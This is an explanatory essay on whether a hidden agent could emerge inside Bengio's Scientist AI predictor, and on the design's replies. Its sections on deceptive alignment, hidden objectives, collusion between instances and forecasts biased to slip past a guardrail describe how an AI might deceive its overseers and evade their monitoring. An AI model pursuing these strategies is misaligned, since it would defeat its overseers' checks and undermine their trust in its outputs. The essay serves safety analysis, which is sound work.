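# Could an agent emerge inside Bengio's Scientist AI? The amortized-inference objection and the replies

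## What the Scientist AI is and how it would be trained

The Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that explains data and estimates how probable statements are, without being trained to bring about anything in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, proposed it with a dozen colleagues in February 2025, and LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, is now developing it. Could a network trained only to give accurate probabilities still end up pursuing goals that nobody gave it?

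The Scientist AI is a response to how companies train their most capable AI systems. Developers first train a language model to continue human-written text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages can instil goals that no one chose. A model that imitates people can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and training it to maximize reward favours subgoals, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any aim. The paper proposes training the Scientist AI only for understanding.

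### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues split agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes in the world to others, all else being equal, and choosing outputs accordingly. A built-in preference is enough, without plans or anything like desire. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to assign high probability to what actually occurred is not goal-directed by this definition, but it becomes goal-directed if its designer arbitrarily gives one class double weight.

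Bengio and his colleagues keep intelligence and restrict the other two pillars. They hold that an AI system needs all three to cause a loss of human control, so removing one should be enough to prevent it, and they restrict two for redundancy. In 2025 they wrote that the design "eliminates" goal-directedness. *The Scientist AI*, a March 2026 LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes the weaker claim that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risk.

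The two restrictions are less independent than they look. The system's only action is to return a probability, and the 2025 argument is that it has no choice even about that, because each query has a single correct answer. This holds if the system returns the correct answer, but a slightly wrong system could be wrong in many ways, so the limit on affordances also depends on how close training comes to the right probabilities.

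### Theories and predictions

The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and a predictor (the authors then called it the "inference machine") uses those theories to answer questions. Both follow Bayesian probability, which starts from a prior, a weight for each theory before any evidence, and updates it on the data. For a theory T and data D, the updated weight is

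P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / Z

Here P(T) is the prior and P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the data if the theory were true. Z is the sum of prior times likelihood over all theories, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. The result is the Bayesian posterior over theories. The prior gives shorter theories more weight. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.

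To answer a question, the ideal system would consult every theory and average the answers, giving each theory its posterior weight. If the question X carries no evidence of its own about which theory is right, the probability of an answer Y is

P(Y | X, D) = sum over all T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Statisticians call this weighted average the posterior predictive. Suppose only two theories fit the data, both equally well, and one is three bits longer. Their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If the chance that some action causes harm is 1 percent under the shorter theory and 90 percent under the longer one, the average is about 11 percent. A system that used only the best theory would report 1 percent. This difference is the main safety reason Bengio and colleagues give for the Bayesian approach, since ordinary training can commit to one explanation when several fit.

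### Why a network has to stand in for the calculation

No computer can carry out these sums for a realistic world model. Bengio and colleagues explain the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet given that it is raining. The reverse question is harder:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet)

The denominator, P(wet), is hard to compute because it requires adding up the probabilities of every way the grass could have become wet. These include rain, snow, sleet and their combinations, as well as causes outside the question, such as someone turning on the sprinklers. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so thirty such facts give more than a billion. The designers want the Scientist AI to take queries about any true-or-false statement that people can write in natural language, mathematics or code.

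Markov chain Monte Carlo methods could approximate the sum separately for each query by moving randomly among the possible cases, but they can be very slow, and they tend to stay near one cluster of likely cases and miss others. Amortized inference instead does most of the computation once, in advance, by training a network to answer queries directly.

In outline, the world model first samples a theory, and the developers simulate a situation by running that theory forwards, which is the easy direction. For example, it rained, the sprinklers stayed off, and the grass got wet. They then give the predictor part of the situation (the grass is wet) and score the probability it returns for another part (it rained). The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. This cycle repeats over a great many simulated situations, limited in number only by computing power. If it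 rained in 700 of every 1,000 simulated cases with wet grass, the answer that scores best on average is 0.7, which is also what the intractable sum would give under the same theories. After training, the network can answer a query in one pass, even one that never came up in training, provided that it generalizes well.

Nobody can list all theories and compute Z, so the world model needs its own training method. Bengio and colleagues point to generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with a frequency proportional to a given score. Here the objects are theories and the score is prior times likelihood, so training doesn't require Z. If one theory scores four times as high as another, the network should produce it four times as often, and the training loss measures departures from that proportion.

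If the loss were exactly zero across all theories, the ratio between any two theories' probabilities would be correct. Since the network's probabilities must add up to one, they would then equal the exact posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this property a requirement on the predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal safety case for the design. Whatever loss the developers choose must be zero for the Bayesian posterior and above zero for every other predictor. The argument doesn't cover queries that assume something with probability zero. For these, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the loss, so the 2025 plan is to detect and reject them.

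### The gap between the target and the network

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "the learned neural network will not be a global optimum" and that finite computing power leaves "room for unexpected behavior". In their 2026 safety case, they call the posterior an idealized and generally intractable target.

The 2025 paper describes two ways training can fall short. The network may miss a good theory that is far from any it has tried, or it may find roughly the right region but get the details wrong. Errors can also compound, because the likelihood of the data under a theory often requires an intractable sum too, and the developers may have to use the predictor to estimate it. It is also unclear whether these methods scale. As of early 2025, researchers had tried them only on short theories about narrow domains, which a network far smaller than the leading models could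 write down.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the error shrinks as computing power grows, and that confidence intervals around each probability can show users where the network is unreliable. The first point guarantees only what happens in the limit. With finite computing power, many different networks have the same small loss, so the loss alone can't be used to determine which of them training has produced. The objection about hidden agency starts from the possibility that one of them is an inner optimizer, a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective.

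### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

Most of the data the system must explain is text, which people write to persuade, entertain or deceive as well as to inform. A network that learns to continue such text learns the writers' habits along with the facts. The proposed remedy is contextualization, which rewrites each record before training to show what kind of evidence it is. It records direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as communication acts, which state that a named source said something at a particular time and place.

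In a flat-Earth example from the 2026 safety case, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, rather than stating the claim as fact. That record is true even though the claim is false. Whether the Earth really accelerates upward becomes a latent variable, which the data never show directly and the predictor must estimate. The developers require that the possible explanations for why someone made a claim always include the claim being true, alongside others such as the beliefs of the person's group. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a website and podcast, Bengio said that even a flood of flat-Earth statements need not shift the estimate, because a group with false beliefs explains them better and also fits everything else known about the planet.

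Users could then phrase a question as a statement in the factual form and get a probability that it is true, whereas a language model gives something a person might say. This would close one route by which human goals could enter the network. The method is still partly a plan, because the 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm. The paper also assumes, subject to testing, that the factual form will keep its meaning in fields where almost every record is somebody's claim.

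### Predictor, Explainer, scaffold and guardrail

By June 2026 the system was divided differently. The predictor is still central and returns a probability for each query. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system can average over several sets of statements to refine a quick first answer. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer the generator and the predictor the estimator, argue that the generator can safely produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator judges them. The need for neutrality therefore falls almost entirely on the predictor.

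The scaffold is the ordinary program code that passes queries to the predictor and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer it applies a guardrail, which asks the predictor for two more probabilities: the chance of some designated harm if the answer goes out, and the chance of the same harm if it does not. The scaffold withholds the answer if the difference, measured in log-odds, reaches a set threshold. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log-odds are their logarithm.)

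LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent probability that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. The scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent (a figure added here for illustration), releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The same check can screen actions proposed by a different AI system, which is the first use Bengio has in mind.

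### Where the claim of non-agency applies

A system with these parts can be an agent. In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that his communication of the idea "could have been better", and that he had focused a lot on non-agentic predictors that could serve as safe oracles. Once an honest predictor exists, he explained, one can ask it how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and use the answers to build a policy for acting. Such an agent is the next step in his research programme after the guardrail. Wiblin wrote that, until recently, the biggest practical objection had been that the world wants agents and the Scientist AI is not one.

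The formal safety case is narrower than that programme. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They assume that the predictor is trained from scratch and that no training signal depends on what its answers cause in the world. Under those assumptions, they bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound may not cover early versions, because LawZero's short-term plan is to adapt existing language models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably would not apply to a first rough system.

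LawZero distinguishes explicit agency, which sits in scaffolding code that people can read and audit, from implicit agency hidden in the predictor. The dispute is about implicit agency. If training left a goal in the predictor's weights, the guardrail would not be an independent check on it, because the guardrail's estimates of harm come from the same predictor.

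## The case that training could produce an agent anyway

Few critics have applied the hidden-agent objection to the Scientist AI by name. Those who discuss the proposal publicly have tended to raise other doubts, such as whether a system that never acts can learn what causes what. Bengio and colleagues apply the objection most directly, asking among the objections to their own safety case whether an inner optimizer could emerge and pursue goals that training never rewarded. The argument is therefore mostly an application of general work on inner alignment, the problem of making a network's own objective match the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named that problem and gave the standard analysis of it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

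### The training objective and the inner objective

Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as an optimizer based on whether it runs an internal search, regardless of what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers also run no search of their own.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is an optimizer that searches through possible network weights for ones with a low loss. It might sometimes find a network that runs a search of its own, which makes the network an inner optimizer. (Hubinger and colleagues say "mesa-optimizer", and they stress that they mean the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it.) The inner objective is whatever the network's search scores its candidates on. Developers write the training objective but not the inner one,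 which survives training only because it led to good outputs on the training data.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the red-seeking agent will navigate just as skilfully to the furniture.

Richer data doesn't always help. In another example from the 2019 paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay in the reward is enough to show that it depends on the lamp and not the button. But an agent that cares about button presses and one that cares about light will get the same score, because training scores only behavior and both will press the button as often as they can.

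### What favours internal search

A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to build a search for it. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 ran an explicit search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues generalize from such cases with a simple model. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and it must cover N situations that each call for a different policy. Producing a network that can apply x bits of search of its own costs f(x) bits. Each situation then receives

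(P − f(x)) / N + x

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose P is 10,000 bits, and producing a search that adds 20 bits in each situation uses 5,000 of them. With ten situations, each gets 1,000 bits if the network has no search and 520 if it has one. With a thousand situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and 25 with it. Internal search therefore helps more as the task becomes more varied. Hubinger and colleagues present their model as a toy one with many questionable simplifications.

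Several features of the predictor and its training could make an agent more likely to emerge. The predictor accepts any true-or-false statement, so its task is about as varied as a task can be. It must also predict people, who plan, and a network that can reason about planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for finding paths through mazes can be shorter to encode than every turn in one long maze.

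Some features of the design make it less likely that the predictor will learn to search internally. Searching takes time, so a limit on computation favours rules of thumb, and the predictor produces its quick answers in a single pass through the network. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes long computations harder. The Explainer explores some possibilities outside the predictor, so the predictor has less to gain from its own search. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a working search if partial versions don't lower the loss.

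In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions that produce inner optimizers "very poorly understood" and said the systems at the time did not produce dangerous ones. They wrote mainly about reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same argument for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

### From low loss to a hidden goal

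Applied to a network that amortizes Bayesian inference, the objection has four steps.

1. Training selects the network by its outputs on sampled queries. This follows from the design, because the loss has no term for how the network arrived at its probabilities.
2. Hard inference rewards internal search and planning. Hubinger and colleagues argue for this without proving it. Working out what a skilled negotiator will do next, or whether a conjecture has a proof, does seem to call for trying out possibilities. How far a network would search, and how far it would rely on rules of thumb, is an open question.
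3. Search needs an objective. This is true by definition, since a search has to score its candidates on something. It leaves open what that something is.
4. Low loss does not fix which objective the network has. The red doors and the lamp show why. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) supports the step more formally: if observers assume nothing about how a system's internal objective relates to the one they can see, they can infer nothing about what it intends in unfamiliar situations. Some bounds become possible in principle if they can assume a connection, for example that pursuing the internal objective served the system well in training.

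Even if all four steps hold, they establish only that the network may be searching for something nobody specified, not that it has a goal about the world. To estimate whether it rained, a network might search for the combination of causes that best fits wet grass. The objective of that search is a good fit, and the search ends when the network outputs a probability. A network might also work through a general's options to predict an attack, but the goal in that calculation is the general's. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, the network would be goal-directed only if it chose which probability to report based on the effects of reporting it.

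The objection assumes that a harmless kind of search can turn into the harmful kind. Hubinger and colleagues make a related assumption. They expect search to give a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### What a single network gives up

An exact Bayesian calculation would use no trained network in which an inner optimizer of this kind could arise. It would also keep track of rival explanations, which can itself be a safeguard. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that uses this safeguard while learning to act as a human demonstrator would. Michael Cohen also co-wrote the Scientist AI papers. The program keeps many models of the demonstrator, each with a posterior weight, and at every step it uses the few with the most weight.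 The probability that it takes an action is the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action. If one model gives two actions 70 and 30 percent, and another gives them 40 and 60 percent, the program takes the first with probability 40 percent and the second with probability 30 percent. The remaining 30 percent of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

A treacherous model can't cause an action by itself, because the action's probability stays low if even one of the consulted models gives it a low probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that the program asks for help less and less often. They also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the program in charge, provided the world responds only to the action and not to who chose it. In a toy test with about half a million candidate models, the program chose restaurants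 for a travel agency's three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit.

These guarantees assume that a correct model of the demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The number of models to consult depends on the prior weight of the correct one, which they have no general method for estimating.

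In an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and his co-authors described the result as a bound on what inner optimizers could accomplish. One commenter replied that searching for a neural network is more like picking the most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Keeping enough competing hypotheses to outweigh the treacherous ones would multiply the compute needed for every answer by the prior weight of all treacherous hypotheses divided by that of the true one. The commenter saw a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more. Another participant hoped that efficient methods could still compare a handful of plausible hypotheses, perhaps by training a set of networks from different random starting points.

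Amortized inference puts the Scientist AI in the position the commenter described. The design averages over theories, but a single network computes the average, so there are no other networks' predictions to compare with it. No bound like Cohen's limits the network's errors. The confidence intervals that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would come from machine-learning methods that estimate a trained predictor's errors, and these methods can miss a kind of error absent from the queries they were trained on.

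A calculation, invented here for illustration, shows how little the average loss may reveal. Suppose a predictor matches the posterior exactly except on one query in a million. On that query the posterior gives a 90 percent chance of harm and the predictor reports 1 percent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats

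where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. That is a large error, but averaged over a million queries it raises the loss by only about 0.0000038 nats. Compare a predictor with no blind spot that answers 51 percent whenever the posterior says 50. If all its queries are of that kind, its average loss is about 0.0002 nats, some fifty times as high. By loss alone, the predictor with the dangerous blind spot is the better of the two. The guardrail wouldn't catch the problem either. If the chance of harm without the answer is also 1 percent, the predictor's figures show no added risk, while the posterior's figures show the odds of harm rising by a factor of 891.

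A long training run might still correct the error, since a billion sampled queries would include about a thousand of the bad ones. The error is therefore most likely to last if it affects queries that training rarely or never samples. An ordinary mistake could also produce the same numbers, so the example is not evidence of a goal. An inner optimizer would make things worse by directing the errors to where they do the most damage.

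### Good behaviour in training as a strategy

A network with the wrong inner objective will usually make mistakes somewhere in training, and training will then adjust it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception they call deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well in training because doing so serves another goal.

Their example is an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make two runs in training and three afterward, and it knows this. If it goes to B on the first run, the update changes its objective to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, its objective survives, and it can reach B on all three later runs.

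For this to happen, the network's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, since otherwise it has nothing to protect. The network must also have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect that selection to end, either because training stops or because the network can act to stop it. Once such a network behaves well purely for strategic reasons, its real objective hardly affects its outputs, so training does little to shape that objective.

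A capable predictor could plausibly learn what its training selects for, because the human writing it is built to explain would include papers about its own design. It could also infer that training runs end. It is much harder to say why it would have an objective that extends across training updates. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favour such an objective, and the most likely setting they name is a task in which actions in one episode have lasting effects on later ones. Answering separate queries about a fixed dataset is not such a task, so deceptive alignment is less likely in the Scientist AI than in an agent trained over long projects, though this doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2026 that a concern remains about an inner optimizer in the weights that "produces generally coherent explanations while steering safety-critical outputs".

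### Do good predictors become agents?

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that a sufficiently capable predictor will tend to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects and considers any route to its objective. They point out that to answer hard questions, a general predictor must constantly decide which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop. Training shapes all these decisions to serve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to obtain more computing power or influence the events it forecasts, using those abilities to improve accuracy would continue the same pattern. Proponents admit that this isn't logically necessary, but they think it is the natural way for such a system to generalize.

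The main reply is that the argument starts from a finished agent that is confined and told to predict, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating from it. Gradient descent improves networks that already partly succeed, and an early, clumsy planner would sometimes mistake training for deployment and distort a forecast to gain something later. The distortion would raise the loss, so the next update would weaken the planner. With a fixed dataset, no later gain could make up for the higher loss.

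Defenders of the argument answer that the planner does not have to make this mistake. It just predicts while it is too weak to think of manipulating anyone, and once it understands its situation, it keeps predicting well until deployment. The loss therefore never distinguishes it from a harmless predictor.

That is true, but the loss also doesn't distinguish a harmless predictor from one that works perfectly in training and crashes on its first day of use, and nobody expects training to produce the crashing one. So for the objection to hold, there must be a reason why training would produce a planner with a goal about the world when so many other networks would score just as well. The best candidate is that planning, unlike crashing, is useful during training. But training rewards the ability to work through whatever goals a question involves, such as the negotiator's or the general's, and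 a network could have that ability in full without holding any one goal of its own from one question to the next.

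## The authors' case that nothing in training rewards an agent

An oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, still affects the world through the people who use its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore accept in their 2025 paper that an oracle with a hidden goal would be dangerous. Even the goal of long-run accuracy would be a problem, because an oracle could forecast better by making the world more predictable. They give five reasons not to expect the Scientist AI to develop goals of its own, and add that emergent agency needs further research.

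### A training signal without consequences

A reinforcement learning agent gets reward by changing its surroundings. Training the Scientist AI changes only the network's parameters, which are scored against a fixed dataset and prior. If a forecast would sway an election, that effect doesn't change the score, so training can't strengthen a habit of making such forecasts. The predictor does train on simulated situations, where a game-playing agent might learn goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that these simulations include no reward signal, and that the queries cover every kind of question, not just how to reach some goal.

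In a public discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter called its account of reinforcement learning "importantly wrong" and expected the contrast with the Scientist AI's training to break down in very capable systems. The contrast is easier to defend if it is only about how the network is scored. Both methods adjust a network's parameters, but in reinforcement learning the score depends on what happened after the network acted.

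In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues sharpened this into consequence invariance, the requirement that no update to the predictor depend on a preference about what its predictions bring about. This excludes both ordinary reinforcement learning and training for anticipated future accuracy. Bengio explained the problem with training for future accuracy in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). If training rewarded fewer errors after deployment, the predictor could gain from biased forecasts that led engineers to give it more computing power.

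The June 2026 safety case extends the rule to the choice between saved versions of the network. It bars developers from picking the version whose published forecasts came true most often, since that version may have done well by influencing events. Developers may still add later observations to a larger dataset for the next training run. One critic of the 2025 paper worried that a predictor could use this to send itself messages, by affecting the world in ways that later appear in its training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run can't reward this, because its dataset is already fixed. That is correct, but a predictor that already had a goal extending beyond the current run could still send such messages.

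The safety case also gives a mathematical definition, which treats the absence of preference as a symmetry. Take any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Call it σ, and write σQ for the predictor Q with its queries relabelled to match. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

J(Q) = J(σQ)

The updates must treat Q and σQ alike too.

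Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. A predictor publishes the chance that the number will go up, and this forecast sets the actual chance, within limits of 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number without being wrong. But up and down are mirror images, and a predictor that respects this symmetry must push up at −3 as hard as it pushes down at 3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing up at both −3 and 3. It can still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues list this as a limit of the protection.

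The exact posterior has the symmetry, but a partly trained network almost certainly lacks it because its errors are lopsided. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, not to each network it produces. If the starting weights favour neither direction, training is exactly as likely to produce a network that steers to 5 as one that steers to −5. This makes each network unlikely only if the probability is split among many equivalent targets. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence on the number of targets a critical caveat but don't analyse it. It may matter a great deal for real harms, since there is no obvious mirror image of people losing the ability to shut a system down.

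A goal could also arise as a by-product of learning to predict. In his slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) claimed that updates that don't depend on outside effects give "no advantage for agentic solutions". This doesn't mean that agentic solutions are at a disadvantage. If the ability to plan lowers the loss and a goal comes with it, training will keep both. The safety case concedes that dangerous predictors could still become more common because of ordinary features such as capability or fit to the data.

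Even so, removing the reward for outcomes should make a difference. Another participant in the 2025 discussion ranked training methods by how directly they select for results in the world. Training on a company's share price over several years ranked highest, and would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning on language models, as practised then, ranked well below that, and training that scores only the output itself ranked last. This is a good reason to expect fewer agents from the Scientist AI's training than from reinforcement learning, though it doesn't show that there would be none.

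### One correct answer per query

Bengio argues in his slides that the training target puts agents at an actual disadvantage. If each query has exactly one correct probability, any answer altered to influence the world is an error, and the loss penalizes it. If two answers were equally correct, a hidden agent could choose between them without penalty.

Only queries that assume something with probability zero lack a single correct answer. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject these queries, as well as those that assume something very improbable, because rounding errors could create similar loopholes.

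The correct answer is unique only relative to a prior. The length of a theory depends on the language used to write it down, so a different language would give different correct answers. But developers choose the prior and the language before training begins, so neither is left to the network.

Imperfect training leaves much more room for deliberate bias. Suppose the posterior gives an event a probability of 30 percent and the predictor gives it 32. The error adds less than 0.001 nats to the loss on that query. If training stops while errors of this size are common, no one can tell from the loss whether an error is deliberate or accidental. Two percentage points seldom matter, but understating a risk by that much can get an answer past the guardrail when the true risk is just above the threshold.

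The commenter who disputed the account of reinforcement learning also suggested that the system could choose between whole world models, since several might fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers. If the system were superintelligent, people might not be able to tell whether it was doing so. The exact posterior allows no such choice, because it averages over all the models with fixed weights, but an approximate predictor may have missed some of them. If it never found a theory that predicts harm, it would understate the risk, and its other answers could all agree with that estimate.

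### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some questions seem to have two correct answers. Suppose a bank run has a 10 percent chance if the published forecast is below 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance otherwise, because a high forecast frightens depositors. A forecast of either 10 percent or 90 percent would then be correct if published. An accurate predictor could give either one, and the choice would largely decide whether the bank survives.

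If developers trained the predictor on how its published forecasts turned out, they could even be rewarding it for forecasts that make the run more likely. If a high forecast made the run 99 percent likely instead of 90, forecasting 99 percent would have an expected loss of about 0.06 nats, against 0.33 for forecasting 10 percent, because near-certain events are easier to predict. Consequence invariance removes this incentive, but it doesn't determine which of the two forecasts to publish.

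The 2025 solution is a counterfactual query in which users ask how likely the run would be if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it unread. That question has only one answer, but the answer describes a world in which nobody uses the predictor. One critic objected that this must reduce accuracy, since people want forecasts so they can act on them. The critic added that a world without the system would also differ in smaller ways, including what its chips and engineers were doing.

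The loss of accuracy is largest when publishing a forecast makes it false. Suppose the chance of a vaccine shortage is 90 percent unless officials order extra, which cuts it to 10 percent, and they order extra only if the forecast is 50 percent or more. The counterfactual query returns 90 percent. Once that figure is published, officials order the extra vaccine, and the forecast is 80 points too high.

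The 2026 papers use a different query that avoids most of this cost. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask how likely the event would be if the predictor were to output some value q, and repeat the question for different values. For the bank, the correct reply is 10 percent when q is 20 percent and 90 percent when q is 70. Each question has one answer, and the predictor takes its own influence into account without having to choose what to publish. The scaffold makes that choice. It looks for a value that remains correct after publication, which in the notation of the safety case means

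q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where y is the event, x is the context and "do" marks something that the system sets from outside. The marker matters because a high forecast from a good forecaster is normally evidence that the bank was already weak. A value that the scaffold sets by hand is no such evidence, so it may change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

For the bank, both 10 and 90 percent satisfy the equation. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest publishing whichever forecast commits least about the future, but that rule can't choose between these two because they are equally far from 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold select the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which would be 10 percent. This is a preference about the world, but it is written in code that people can inspect. No value satisfies the equation for the vaccine shortage, so the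 scaffold would select the forecast with the smallest discrepancy. A forecast of 50 percent misses by 40 points, and every other forecast misses by more.

All of this depends on answering the "if you were to output q" questions correctly, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this "remains an open problem". Before deployment, there are no records of how people react to this predictor. The safety case includes a proposal to stage small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the data. It is uncertain whether a network could generalize from those situations to a bank run.

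Neither kind of query restrains an agent that is already present. Telling the predictor to assume that nobody will read its answer changes which answer is correct, but people will still read it, and a hidden agent could act on that. As a backup, the 2025 paper uses a second instance of the Scientist AI to judge whether releasing the first one's answer would do harm. The commenter in the 2025 discussion objected that counterfactual queries fail if there is collusion. That concern is reasonable because two instances of the same network would share any goal in its weights.

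### No memory between queries

An agent usually keeps track of its goals and situation, and updates this record as things change. The predictor has no such record, because its output depends only on the current query and it can't store anything for later. This makes it hard for it to follow a plan whose next step depends on how the last one went. For example, an agent trying to win a user's trust over several weeks would need to know how far it had got.

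A fixed policy needs no memory, because the weights are the same for every query and a goal stored in them is always present. A network could understate the risk whenever it is queried about data-centre security, and thousands of copies would do the same without communicating.

Bengio and colleagues grant that a hidden agent might also work out its situation from clues in the query. Their first safeguard is not to mention the AI system in the query, and their second is to state in the query that the system is cut off from the world. The commenter thought a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself anyway.

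The 2026 design makes the first safeguard difficult to keep. The guardrail must estimate what would happen if the Scientist AI released a given answer, so the query has to refer to the system. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues also allows the query to include a history of earlier queries. This history could help the guardrail detect harm that builds up over many answers, but it would also let a hidden agent see how far its plan had progressed.

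### What a hidden agenda would cost

The last of the 2025 arguments is about theories that explain the data but also contain hidden goals. Adding ten bits of "agentic instructions" to a theory would divide its prior weight by 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate agency to take many more than ten bits. Changing a theory's causal mechanisms to make room for an agent would probably also make the theory fit real data less well.

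They are responding to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued in 2016 that a theory can contain agents without being much longer. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program that outputs a string of symbols less weight the longer the program is. Mark Xu expands on it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can specify the laws of a whole universe, as the rules of the Game of Life do for a grid of cells. If the laws are hospitable, running the program for long enough produces beings with preferences, who gradually gain control of their universe. The program must also specify which part of that universe to read as its output, for example one cell sampled at regular intervals. Beings who worked this out could take over the cell, make its output match the data that people in another world were using, and then change the output when an important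 decision depended on the next prediction.

The beings arise only when such a program runs, and no part of the program describes them. The 1,024-fold penalty for ten extra bits therefore doesn't apply to them.

Others dispute Christiano's argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. Beings inside a program therefore could not compute it or simulate anyone else using it, so it is unclear how they would search for worlds that use it. Other critics accept that such programs exist but doubt that they make up most of the prior.

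The Scientist AI's theories are also more restricted than arbitrary programs, since they consist of causal mechanisms that each have only a few direct causes. The 2026 safety case requires every future event to follow a mechanism that also operated in the past, which makes it harder for a theory to fit all the data so far but predict a different pattern later. A theory can still do this, because a mechanism can include a condition that no past event has met.

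In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues add that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent. If that model gained much weight, its predictions of the harm the agent would do would make the guardrail more cautious. This argument works for a human plotter whom a theory describes as part of our world, but less well against Christiano's beings, who control what the theory predicts and could make it predict no harm.

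Limited computation is a better answer to Christiano. His argument doesn't account for running time, and simulating a universe until it produces intelligent life would take vastly more computation than any predictor has. It is less clear whether agents would still appear in a prior that penalizes programs for running time as well as length.

Computation is also the only one of these penalties that applies to the predictor's own weights. The prior on length applies to theories in the world model, whereas gradient descent finds the network's weights. Training may loosely favour simple networks, but nothing in the 2025 argument implies that ten extra bits of goal would make a network a thousand times less likely. Limits on computation do constrain the network, because it has too few resources to predict everything well. Any it used to plan a takeover would make its predictions worse elsewhere,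 and training would push against that. A deceptively aligned network would need still more computation to tell when good behaviour had stopped serving its goal.

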